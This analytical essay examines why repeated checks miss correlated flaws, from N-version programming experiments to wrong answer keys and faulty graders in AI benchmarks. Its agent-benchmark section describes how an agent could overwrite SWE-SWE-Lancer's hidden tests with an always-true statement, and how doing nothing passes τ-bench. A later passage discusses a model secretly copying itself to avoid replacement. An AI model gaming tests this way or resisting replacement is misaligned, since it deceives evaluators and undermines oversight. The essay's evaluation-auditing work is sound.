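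Bugs that their own authors fixed lasted 0.88 years, compared with 2.59 years for bugs that someone else fixed. Qu concludes that developers should keep long-term ownership of their code. This may be good advice, but the bugs left for others to fix will be older even if ownership has no effect, because authors often notice a mistake while they are still working on the feature and can't fix anything after they have moved to another job.

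### What the cheap discoveries suggest

Claude Mythos Preview's thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000. At $200 an hour, that would pay for 100 hours of an expert's time, enough to read 30,000 lines at 300 lines an hour. That is a small part of the operating system, but an expert who happened to choose the few thousand lines that handle incoming TCP data could have finished them in a couple of days.

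Carlini's method for finding the 23-year-old Linux flaw was even simpler. According to InfoQ, he used a short script to run Claude Code on each of the kernel's source files in turn. He told Claude Code that it was playing in a capture-the-flag contest, where the organisers usually hide flaws for players to find, and asked for the most serious vulnerability in each file.

The flaw was in the server code for NFS, a system for sharing files over a network. A computer that locks a file can identify itself with a name of up to 1,024 bytes. If a second computer asks for the same lock, the server refuses and includes the first computer's name in its reply. With the longest name, the reply is 1,056 bytes, but the programmers had set aside only 112 bytes for it. The server writes the rest over other parts of its memory, and an attacker who controls both computers can choose some of what it writes.

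The best argument that nobody was looking is that this is a familiar kind of mistake. Programmers have known for decades that they should check whether data fits the space they reserve for it. Finding the flaw took some knowledge of NFS, but a specialist who looked for bugs in the lock code would have had a good chance of finding it. The script's main advantage was that it opened every file, including the dull ones. A human team would have needed a lot of time to do the same, and most files would have turned up nothing.

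The best evidence that finding these flaws took a different reader comes from Carlini's attempt to repeat the work with older models. Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, released eight and six months earlier, found only a small fraction of what Opus 4.6 had found. They would open every file just as readily, so attention alone wasn't enough. The comparison covers Carlini's findings as a whole, and an older model might still have found the NFS flaw. But it is evidence against the idea that anyone who opened the right files would have seen what was wrong. The experiment by Braz and colleagues is further evidence against it, because 45 reviewers couldn't find the negative number even after a warning.

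Like the OpenBSD prompt, the script's instructions presupposed a flaw. The request for the most serious one also resembles Taylor's instruction to pick the item most like a target, and both produce candidates even where there is nothing to find. Carlini had several hundred crashes that he had not yet had time to confirm. Somebody has to decide yes or no on each, and that kind of decision brought the misses back in Gillies and Kosovicheva's experiment. The risk of misses at this stage may be fairly low for now, because people who expect most reports to be real have less reason to dismiss one too quickly. A Linux maintainer said that reports to the kernel's security list had risen from two or three a week to between five and ten a day, and that most were correct.

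Inattention probably explains more of the Linux flaw's long survival than habituation does, because there is little sign that many people had read that code as an attacker would. EDK II is harder to explain this way, since people had checked that package repeatedly. To help separate the explanations, researchers could give experienced auditors the original code for several of these flaws, mixed with sound code of the same age, and warn only half of them that some of it is vulnerable. If most of the auditors found the flaws within a day or two without a warning, the main problem was that nobody had looked. If only the warned group found them, reviewers had missed the flaws because they didn't expect any. If hardly anyone in either group found them, the flaws took more skill to find than these auditors had.

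## Why does repeating a check add so little?

Flaws differ in difficulty, and those that get past the first reader are mostly the hard ones, which the second reader will probably miss too. The estimate that five readers will all miss a flaw only about once in 400 times doesn't account for this, because it assumes that their misses are independent.

### Flaws that are hard for everyone

Let θ (theta) be the chance that a randomly chosen reviewer misses a particular flaw. If two reviewers work separately, the chance that they both miss it is θ × θ, or θ². Averaging this over all flaws gives the chance that they both miss a flaw picked at random:

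P(both miss) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E stands for the average. The first term on the right is the simple calculation, the average miss rate squared. The second is the variance of θ, which measures how much the flaws differ in difficulty. A variance can't be negative, so the simple calculation underestimates how often both reviewers miss a flaw, unless all flaws are equally hard to find. This is true even if the reviewers never communicate.

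Eckhardt and Lee (1985) developed this model for separately written programs in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. Their θ was the share of programmers whose program would fail on a given input. They proved that these programs fail independently only if θ is the same for practically every input. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) applied the same mathematics to repeated checks of one program in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*.

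Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer has a 10 percent chance of missing each flaw in one half of all flaws and a 90 percent chance of missing each flaw in the other half. The average miss rate is 50 percent and the variance is 0.16, so two reviewers both miss 0.5² + 0.16 = 0.41, or 41 percent, of flaws.

| Number of reviews | Flaws missed by all, simple calculation | Flaws missed by all, mixed difficulty |
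|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 41% |
| 5 | 3% | 30% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 6% |

Out of 100 flaws, the first review finds 50, the second nine and the tenth about two. The first review removes nearly all the easy flaws, so 45 of the 50 that remain are hard. After the second review, each one finds only about a tenth of what is left. It would take about 60 reviews to leave only 0.1 percent of the flaws unfound, which the simple calculation predicts after ten. When several checks miss the same flaws because those flaws are hard for all of them, the misses are called correlated. A similar mixture of easy and hard flaws could explain the long tail of bug lifetimes in the Linux kernel.

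Real flaws can differ even more than this. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) cites an analysis of problem reports from large IBM systems, in which a third of the faults would each have caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Testers who imitated ordinary use would have had almost no chance of finding one of these, however often they repeated the tests.

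The extreme case is an automated test with fixed inputs, like the bus company's nightly tests of an unchanged fare function. Every θ is then 0 or 1, so θ² = θ, and a second run finds nothing the first missed.

### Adding a different method

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that people write using different methods. Applied to checking, it says that if methods A and B have miss rates θA and θB for a given flaw, then

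P(both miss) = E[θA θB] = E[θA] E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The last term, the covariance, is positive if flaws that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. Two different methods can therefore do better than independence would predict, but using the same method twice never can.

This is why a weaker method can be a better second check than a repeat of the stronger one. In the invented example, suppose a tool misses 60 percent of the easy flaws and 60 percent of the hard ones. It is worse than a reviewer on average, but one review followed by the tool misses 0.5 × 0.6 = 30 percent of flaws, while two reviews miss 41 percent. A second reviewer would miss 82 percent of the flaws the first missed, because most of them are hard. A second review would be the better choice only if the tool missed more than 82 percent of those flaws.

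More generally, adding a weaker method B beats repeating A if

E[θA] × (E[θB] − E[θA]) < Var(θA) − Cov(θA, θB)

The left side is the loss from B's higher miss rate, and the right side is the gain from using two methods that tend to miss different flaws.

Littlewood and colleagues estimated these quantities from an experiment on railway signalling software. Researchers trained computer science students either to check code by reading it or to test how it behaved. The students examined two simulated signalling programs, each containing eight faults of kinds the researchers had seen at real contractors. The results cover 27 checkers and 36 testers. The two groups had trouble with different faults. For example, 15 percent of checkers and 94 percent of testers missed one fault, while 81 percent of checkers and 28 percent of testers missed another.

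| Two rounds of work | Faults missed, simple calculation | Faults missed, using the data for each fault |
|---|---|---|
| Checking twice | 18.1% | 24.4% |
| Testing twice | 23.3% | 30.6% |
| Checking once and testing once | 20.6% | 18.9% |

Testing was the weaker method, but combining it with one round of checking worked better than checking twice. This comparison is calculated from individual students' results, because the students didn't work in pairs, and 16 faults are a small sample.

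Adding a different method isn't always better than repeating the same one. Checkers did badly on faults in the labels for train routes, which made up a quarter of all faults. Littlewood and colleagues estimated that if such faults had made up half of the total, testing twice would have been very slightly better than testing once and checking once. Choosing the best combination therefore takes some knowledge of which faults a program is likely to contain.

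### The Knight and Leveson experiment

The best-known test of independence involved N-version programming, in which several people or teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and follows the majority. If three versions each fail independently on one input in 1,000, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an experiment with 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification, and the researchers told them not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because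 a common set might have filtered out mistakes that several programs shared. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, including two inputs on which eight failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) estimates that there would have been about 127 shared failures if the programs had failed independently.

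Some of the shared mistakes were in geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed whenever the second did. All the shared mistakes in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so common teaching doesn't fully explain them.

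Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students disputed the result. They argued that the student programmers had worked too casually, that the task was too small to allow much diversity, and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had followed Avizienis's published method, and that their programs were at least as reliable as those in the critics' own experiments. They also pointed out that the critics had counted identical faults without testing statistically whether the programs failed together, which can happen even when their faults are quite different.

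The objection about process was reasonable but needed experimental support, and later evidence went against it. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics analysed 20 programs written with a method close to the one the critics preferred, and the team also rejected the assumption that the programs fail independently.

N-version programming still made the system much more reliable on average in Knight and Leveson's experiment, though less so than if the programs had failed independently. Groups of three programs that voted failed on an average of 0.004 percent of inputs, compared with 0.07 percent for single programs. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini add that some groups of three were less reliable than some single programs.

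*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Various combinations of model, coding tool and programming language produced 48 working programs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of them made the same geometrical mistake in calculating the smallest circle that contains three points. Taking the majority answer of three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but most of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program. Without that program, single programs would have averaged about 173 failures.

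These experiments measured mistakes people made when writing programs, but the people who check a program may share the programmers' misunderstandings. Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made several programs fail together. They suggest that people who design tests are also likely to make the mistakes that programmers often make.

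### When the check itself may be faulty

So far we have assumed that every flaw has some chance of being discovered. But a test may be unable to detect a particular flaw no matter how often it is run, and the people who run it usually can't be sure whether this is the case.

As a second illustration with invented numbers, suppose a program has a 10 percent chance of containing a certain kind of flaw. The test has a 20 percent chance of being unable to detect that kind. If it can detect it, each run has a 90 percent chance of finding the flaw when it is present. The test never raises a false alarm.

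In a hypothetical set of 1,000 such programs, 100 have the flaw, and the test cannot detect it in 20 of those. The first run finds the flaw in 72 of the other 80. That leaves 928 programs that pass, of which 28, or 3.0 percent, are flawed. A second run finds about seven more, which lowers the share to 2.3 percent. Further runs will find the one remaining flaw that the test can detect, but none of the 20 that it can't.

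| Passes in a row | Chance of a flaw | Chance of a flaw if the test certainly isn't blind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 3.0% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.11% |
| 3 | 2.2% | 0.01% |
| Any larger number | 2.2% | closer and closer to zero |

If *p* is the chance of a flaw before testing and *b* is the chance that the test is blind to it, the floor is

*pb* / (*pb* + 1 − *p*)

The number of passes doesn't appear in this formula. More passes also provide very little evidence about *b*, because most programs are sound and would pass whether the test worked or not. Even endless passes would raise the chance that the test is blind only from 20 to 22 percent.

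Only a demonstration that the test can detect this kind of flaw would lower the floor. Somebody could plant such a flaw in a copy of the program and run the test on it, as in mutation testing, and either result would be more informative than another pass. If the test detects the planted flaw, *b*, the chance that the test is blind to this kind of flaw, falls to zero, and a single pass on the real program leaves a 1.1 percent chance of a flaw instead of 3.0 percent. If the test misses it, *b* rises to 71 percent and the floor rises to 7.4 percent.

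The planted flaw has to resemble the real one, though. If it is so easy to find that a test that can't detect the real flaw would still catch it half the time, catching it lowers the floor only to 1.3 percent.

A different test can also help. If a second test also has a 20 percent chance of being unable to detect the flaw, for unrelated reasons, one pass from each test lowers the chance of a flaw to 0.9 percent. But the reasons may be related, particularly if the same people designed both tests.

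Small doubts of this kind matter most when a check is supposed to give near certainty. Encryption relies on very large prime numbers, and programs look for them by running a randomised test many times on each candidate. In theory, every extra run makes a mistake much less likely. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) allowed for a small chance of a systemic failure that would affect all the runs, and found that some analyses had underestimated the error rate by a factor of up to 2⁸⁰, or about a trillion trillion.

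They also show that too much agreement can reduce confidence. Suppose each genuine reviewer objects to 90 percent of flawed changes and 30 percent of sound ones. Suppose also a 5 percent chance that nobody is reading and every change gets approved. If a change starts with a 10 percent chance of being flawed, two approvals reduce that to 1.3 percent. After ten approvals it is back up to 6.7 percent, because at least one of ten genuine reviewers would probably have objected even to a sound change, so unanimous approval suggests that nobody is reading.

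The same reasoning applies to written arguments. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that a risk assessment gives the probability of a disaster only assuming its main argument is correct, and applies this to reports on the safety of particle physics experiments. Suppose a report puts a risk at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is wrong, and if it is wrong, the risk is one in 1,000. The overall risk is then about one in a million, almost all of it from the possible error in the argument. Recalculating the original figure more precisely would hardly change this.

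### What repetition is good for

Repeating a check is most useful when the program has changed. Suppose each new version has a 1 percent chance of introducing a fault of a kind that a test detects 90 percent of the time. If nobody runs the test, the program has an 18 percent chance of containing at least one such fault after 20 versions. Running the test on every version reduces that to about 2 percent if it always misses the same faults, and to about 0.1 percent if its misses are random. This is a strong reason to re-run tests automatically, even though they might miss other faults.

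Repeating a check also helps catch flaws missed through random lapses. In the first illustration, a second review reduces the remaining share of easy flaws from 10 percent to 1 percent. That alone often makes a second reader worth having, even if a tenth reader is not.

Running the same kind of test on fresh inputs also differs from rerunning it on the old ones. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini calculate that about 4,600 random trials without a failure give 99 percent confidence that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 uses. Such evidence has the same limits as any other track record.

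Finally, repetition averages out noise. An AI model may answer the same question differently each time, so one run can give a misleading score. If the result of a run has a variance of σ² and the runs are independent, the average squared error of the mean of *n* runs is

bias² + σ²/*n*

More runs reduce the second term but don't change the first. If the answer key is wrong on ten of 500 chemistry questions, a model that always gives the correct answer will score 98 percent, whether the developer runs the evaluation once or a thousand times.

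## Have model evaluations carried errors in the same way?

Real answer keys are often worse than the invented one, which had ten mistakes in 500 chemistry questions. Auditors have also found errors in the tests used to grade AI-written code, in models that grade other models, and in the software that runs evaluations. Most of these errors lasted months or a few years rather than decades, but many got past several expert reviewers.

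### Wrong answer keys

ImageNet is a collection of photographs that researchers have used since 2012 to compare programs that recognise objects. Each photograph has one label, and a program scores a point when it gives the same label. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ImageNet and nine other popular test sets. They used trained models to flag labels that conflicted with the models' predictions, then showed flagged items to five people each. On average across the ten test sets, at least 3.3 percent of the labels were wrong. In ImageNet, about 6 percent were wrong.

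The true share of wrong labels in ImageNet was higher than the 2021 estimate, because people had checked only flagged images. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports that trained annotators relabeled the whole test set and found about 12 percent of the original labels wrong. One photograph labeled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, an American snake that looks almost the same. The annotators traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. A model trained on similar mistakes would predict the same wrong label and never flag the image, which may partly explain the lower estimate.

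When Northcutt and colleagues corrected the labels, the ranking of the models they compared stayed the same, so the errors had little effect on that comparison. The errors may matter more now, because the new labels raise scores by at most 1.2 percent for models trained on ImageNet but by 5 to 6 percent for general models that handle both text and images. Part of the gain comes from a more generous scoring rule, which accepts any correct label when a picture shows several objects.

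Wrong keys also matter more as models improve. Suppose a share *w* of the keys is wrong, and a model gives the truly correct answer to a share *a* of all questions, whether or not the key is right. If it never matches a wrong key, the share of its apparent failures that are really the key's fault is

*w* / (*w* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *a*))

With 5 percent of keys wrong, this gives:

| Questions the model really gets right | Apparent failures caused by the key |
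|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
| 90% | 34% |
| 99% | 84% |

Benchmark makers who keep only the questions that models fail will unintentionally collect questions with wrong answer keys. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined ImageNet-Hard, a set selected this way, and found that about 36 percent of its labels were wrong.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions, includes only questions that leading models had failed. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the research organisation FutureHouse compared the chemistry and biology answers with published research and found about 29 percent of them wrong or misleading. The experts who originally reviewed the questions had spent only a few minutes on each and were not required to check the answers fully.

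*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) then reviewed the whole set using subject experts and AI models. It accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The revisions fixed ambiguous wording and missing information as well as wrong answers, so these counts don't mean that three-quarters of the answers were wrong. But eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the new version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had been faulty.

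FrontierMath had more careful authors but still contained many errors. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted its problems, which typically take a researcher several hours. In May 2026, Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) put the figure at 42 percent. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Checking an answer to such a problem can take nearly as long as solving it, so reviewers may have relied on the author.

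### Finding wrong keys with the models themselves

If a key is right, better models should match it more often. If it is wrong, they should match it less often. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, turned this into a test. They assumed that the chance that a model matches the key is

P(match) = *c* + (*d* − *c*) × *L*(*a*(*s* − *b*))

Here *s* is the model's skill, *b* is the question's difficulty, *a* is how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones, and *L* is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. The chance of a match therefore moves from *c* for the weakest models to *d* for the strongest. Land and Bikel fitted two curves to each question, one with *d* = 1 and one with *d* = 0, and looked for questions that the second curve fitted better.

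They applied this to 114 models and about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks. GPT-5.4, combining the opinions of several strong models, judged that 95 percent of the 200 most suspicious questions had a wrong answer key. In one of these, the answer marked as better claimed that women are expected to take the lead in Japanese business meetings. Because the method relies on the strong models' opinions, it would miss any mistake they all make.

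Models share many mistakes. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) flagged cybersecurity questions on which at least half of the models agreed on an answer that differed from the key. Among roughly 1,000 flagged questions that it checked, the key was wrong in 238 cases and right in 653. Agreement among half the models is therefore poor evidence that a key is wrong. It probably helps to know whether the stronger models are the ones that disagree with the key.

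An error in an answer key can also carry over into later benchmarks. Land and Bikel found that newer benchmarks built from older sets of mathematics and general-knowledge questions contained errors from those sets, sometimes in many variants. Such reuse is common. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 42.6 percent took data from earlier benchmarks.

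### Coding tests that reject correct work

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether models can fix real problems in open-source Python projects. A model gets the code and a description of the problem. The grader then runs the tests that the project's developers added when they fixed the problem, plus older tests of functions that should still work. The developers wrote the new tests to check their own fix, but the benchmark uses them to judge any fix.

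OpenAI knew this caused trouble. In 2024 it had three software engineers review each of 1,699 of the problems, and released the 500 that seemed sound as SWE-bench Verified. The results mattered for safety as well as marketing, since OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes autonomous software engineering as a key component of one of the risk levels in the company's safety framework.

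A year later, Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, were confident that only 5 to 10 percent of the set was flawed, partly because of the three reviewers and partly because the projects' maintainers had accepted every original fix. They also inspected 40 of the 85 problems that five leading systems had all failed, and judged 14 of the 40 invalid.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a larger audit. The company had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent of these, or about 82 problems, which means that at least 16 percent of the full set of 500 is seriously flawed.

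Over a third of the audited problems had tests that were too narrow. In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the problem description, so a model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. Another 19 percent had tests that were too wide. In one of these, the tests covered three bugs that the developers had fixed together, but the description covered only one.

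If the tests for 16 percent of the problems reject correct work, a model that relies only on the description should struggle to score much above 84 percent. The best published score had reached 80.9 percent, and some of that came from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning showed that it remembered a setting from the project's release notes that the hidden tests required. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for at least some tasks.

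OpenAI said it stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified because of the faulty tests and this exposure to the answers. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, a newer benchmark of 731 public tasks that also takes its tests from the history of real projects. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later withdrew that recommendation and estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the withdrawal to 8 July 2026, less than five months after the recommendation.

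In the new audit, an automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of these broken, while a separate group of engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. By the engineers' count, 34 percent of the benchmark was broken, including 9 percent mainly because the tests were too easy to pass. Correct solutions should usually fail the other 25 percent, yet the best model had scored 80.3 percent on the benchmark. Either the model met unstated requirements, by guessing or from memory, or the engineers judged some tasks too harshly.

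### Coding tests that accept wrong work

Both Brand and Denain's inspection and OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified started from tasks that models failed. This is a good way to find tests that are too strict, but it can't find wrong solutions that pass. Finding those requires auditors to check passing solutions too.

*UTBoost* (2025) added new tests to SWE-bench Verified and repaired the program that reads the test results. It found 169 incorrect patches (proposed changes to the code) that had passed, and 11 of the 45 positions on the leaderboard changed. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that the benchmark also inflated scores by running only the test files that the original developers had modified for their fix.

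Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) did the most demanding version of this work in *SWE-ABS*. They looked for relevant code that the existing tests never ran, then generated plausible but wrong patches to find what the tests still missed. This is mutation testing applied to a benchmark. The stronger tests rejected about 20 percent of the patches that had passed. The top agent dropped to fifth place, with its score falling from 78.8 to 62.2 percent.

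Stronger tests may also reject some correct patches, a fault OpenAI found in the original tests. Rejecting correct patches lowers scores and accepting incorrect ones raises them, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. A model that remembers the original fix passes tests that are too narrow, while a careless model benefits more from tests that are too weak.

The research organisation METR (2026) compared the benchmark with a different standard, whether a project would accept the patch. The Decoder reports that four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written contributions. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for how inconsistent such decisions are. Maintainers also care about whether code is easy to read and maintain, so the rejected patches were not necessarily wrong. METR adds that a human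 developer would have been able to respond to comments and try again.

The overly strict tests are more worrying for safety, because a test that fails correct work could delay a company's discovery that a model has become dangerously capable.

### Agents that pass without doing the task

An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by running commands or changing a database. Grading agents is harder because they can complete a task, or appear to complete it, in many ways. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. The checklist covers whether a task can be solved only by an agent with the ability being tested, whether the grader passes only agents that succeeded, and whether the report discloses the benchmark's weaknesses. They applied it to ten popular benchmarks and found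 faulty tasks in seven, faulty grading in seven, and inadequate reporting in all ten.

One of the ten, τ-bench, tests customer-service agents. In 38 percent of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the grader checks that the database hasn't changed. An agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes all of these tasks. Its overall score of 38 percent was higher than that of an agent based on GPT-4o.

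SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive. The password prevented an agent from reading the tests but not from replacing them, so an agent could overwrite them with a statement that is always true, such as 1 = 1, and score 100 percent without doing any of the work.

KernelBench checks AI-written code for graphics chips by running it on random arrays of numbers. These tests varied the numbers but never the arrays' shape or memory layout. Code that worked only for the usual shape could pass, which made the success rate about 31 percentage points too high. The five million test runs on FFmpeg may have had the same limitation, since they never included the one unusual quantity needed to trigger the flaw.

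Errors can also lower scores. OSWorld includes tasks on live websites, and changes to those sites after its release broke 13 of the 46 tasks in one section, which made a leading agent's score there 28 points too low. The original tasks were correct when written, just as the range of velocities that Ariane 5 inherited had been correct for Ariane 4.

An agent could score 100 percent on SWE-Lancer by cheating, but that doesn't show that anyone got a published result that way. The figures for KernelBench and OSWorld are stronger evidence because they come from programs and agents that people had evaluated.

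Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to improve CVE-Bench, which measures whether agents can attack websites. For one type of attack, the grader looked for the command `SLEEP` in the database's log, but the command could appear there without running. For another, agents succeeded in every trial run, which was suspicious. They could contact the target server directly instead of making the website do it. Fixing the first fault alone removed an overestimate of 32.5 percent.

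The software around a model affects its score even when it has no bug. Brand and Denain found that a DeepSeek model scored 33 percent on SWE-bench Verified with their tools, while the company reported 57.6 percent with different ones. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, an upgrade to this software in February 2026 raised scores significantly, so Epoch re-evaluated the main models and hides older results by default. The page's change log also lists a bug in counting the output of Google's models, which Epoch doesn't expect to have affected existing scores. Epoch now labels the whole benchmark as flawed.

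### Models that grade other models

Exact matching can grade a multiple-choice answer but not an essay, so developers often use one model to grade another. Bean and colleagues found model grading in 17.1 percent of the benchmarks they reviewed. The grader then becomes a trusted component, and its mistakes affect every model it grades.

If a grader passes a share *h* of correct answers and a share *f* of incorrect ones, a model that is really right on a share *r* of questions will score

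*f* + (*h* − *f*) × *r*

Suppose the grader passes 95 percent of correct answers (*h*) and 10 percent of wrong ones (*f*). A model that is right 30 percent of the time (*r*) scores 35.5 percent, and one that is right 80 percent of the time scores 78 percent. The grader therefore overstates the weak model's accuracy and slightly understates the strong one's. Anyone who knows *h* and *f* can calculate *r* from the score, but both rates depend on the material being graded.

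*Hard or Mislabeled?* produced very different estimates of the share of wrong labels depending on how it measured its model judges' error rates. For ImageNet-Hard's images from sources other than ImageNet, it had only the model judges' ratings, which it corrected for those error rates. The estimates ranged from 42 to 87 percent when the error rates were measured on four different sets of ImageNet images. The estimate was 48 percent when they were measured against human labels.

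Graders also differ in strictness. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) audited a test set of 8,552 pairs of AI replies, in which people had marked the better reply, and flagged 450 pairs for closer inspection. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 191 label errors among those 450. When two other models judged the same pairs, at least two of the three models agreed on 118 errors, and all three agreed on only 38. Someone could report any of these three counts as the result of an AI audit.

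Human judgment isn't a perfect standard either. In an earlier study that Volkov and colleagues describe, annotators re-examined difficult images where GPT-4o had disagreed with them, and accepted its answer in about half of the cases. Simpler automated graders also make mistakes, as in two of the benchmark problems above. WebArena's model judge accepted an empty reply as correct when the expected answer was "N/A", and nobody had measured the judge's accuracy beforehand. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) found errors in benchmarks where an agent must follow a written policy. The program that produced the reference answers and the program that checked them shared these errors, so the check could not expose them.

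As a safeguard, several benchmarks test the graders themselves, but Land and Bikel found wrong answer keys in those too. On the preference questions with wrong keys, one model designed to score replies matched the key 78 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for similar models, and those matches raised its benchmark score. Its developers may have trained it on the same data or tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

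### Does the score measure what its name suggests?

An evaluation can support the wrong conclusion even if its answer key and grader are perfect. Psychologists call a test valid if it measures what it claims to measure. Bean and colleagues found that 78.2 percent of benchmark papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4 percent offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results.

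One of the reviewers' examples is a benchmark that borrows questions from a mathematics exam where calculators aren't allowed. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score may be a poor measure of its arithmetic with larger numbers, even though every answer in the key is right. A benchmark that offers no evidence of validity may still be valid, and two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately in their judgments.

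*Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) makes a related argument about safety evaluations, many of which describe a situation in a few sentences and ask a model what it would do. TrustLLM, for instance, asks the model to choose, as a babysitter, between exposing a child to something lethal and keeping the child safe. Anyone who concludes from such answers that a model is safe has to assume that it will do what it said it would when it acts through tools, and that its behaviour in some situations carries over to others.

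Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young focus on the first assumption. They imagine telling a model in a questionnaire that its developer will replace it tomorrow, and asking whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent working at that company would instead receive emails, documents and chat about lunch. It would have to notice that the replacement concerned it, and nobody would suggest that it could copy itself. It would also act over many steps, with each result affecting the next step. A model might honestly answer "no" and still behave differently as an agent, because it can't necessarily predict its own behaviour. It may also recognise the question as a test.

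They accept that their evidence is preliminary and that only experiments can settle how well answers predict actions. Questionnaires can still serve as a warning, because a developer would have good reason to worry about a model that chose to endanger the child. The right answer is much weaker evidence of safety, since any model that knows what people approve of can give it. TrustLLM has over 500 citations, but the number of researchers who took its scores as evidence about agents is unknown.

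### How similar are these errors to old software flaws?

| Error | What people assumed | What exposed it | How long it stood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong ImageNet labels | Lightly trained workers label pictures reliably | Comparing labels with predictions, then relabelling the images | Up to 9 years before the 2021 audit |
| Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam | A few minutes of expert review is enough | Comparing answers with published research | Under a year |
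| Faulty FrontierMath problems | Expert authors and reviewers catch mistakes | An AI-assisted review | About 19 months |
| SWE-bench Verified rejects correct fixes | Tests written for one fix can judge any fix | Asking why models kept failing the same tasks | 18 months |
| SWE-bench Verified accepts wrong fixes | A patch that passes the tests solves the problem | Adding tests | Under a year |
| τ-bench rewards inaction | An unchanged database shows a correct refusal | Scoring an agent that does nothing | About a year |

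The most common explanation for these cases is that people trusted an answer key, a grader or a developer's tests because somebody competent had produced them. The label "Verified" was accurate in that three engineers had read each problem, but it discouraged others from questioning the problems. OpenAI then trusted a second benchmark with the same basic weakness.

Positive test bias fits the cases in which graders accepted bad work. The graders for τ-bench and KernelBench had been shown, or could at least be expected, to accept good work, but they hadn't been tested on enough bad work. Inattention fits Humanity's Last Exam, where reviewers had a few minutes per question, and the benchmarks that copied older answer keys without rechecking them. These cases offer little support for habituation, because most reviewers saw each item once and nobody measured whether they became less careful as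 they went on.

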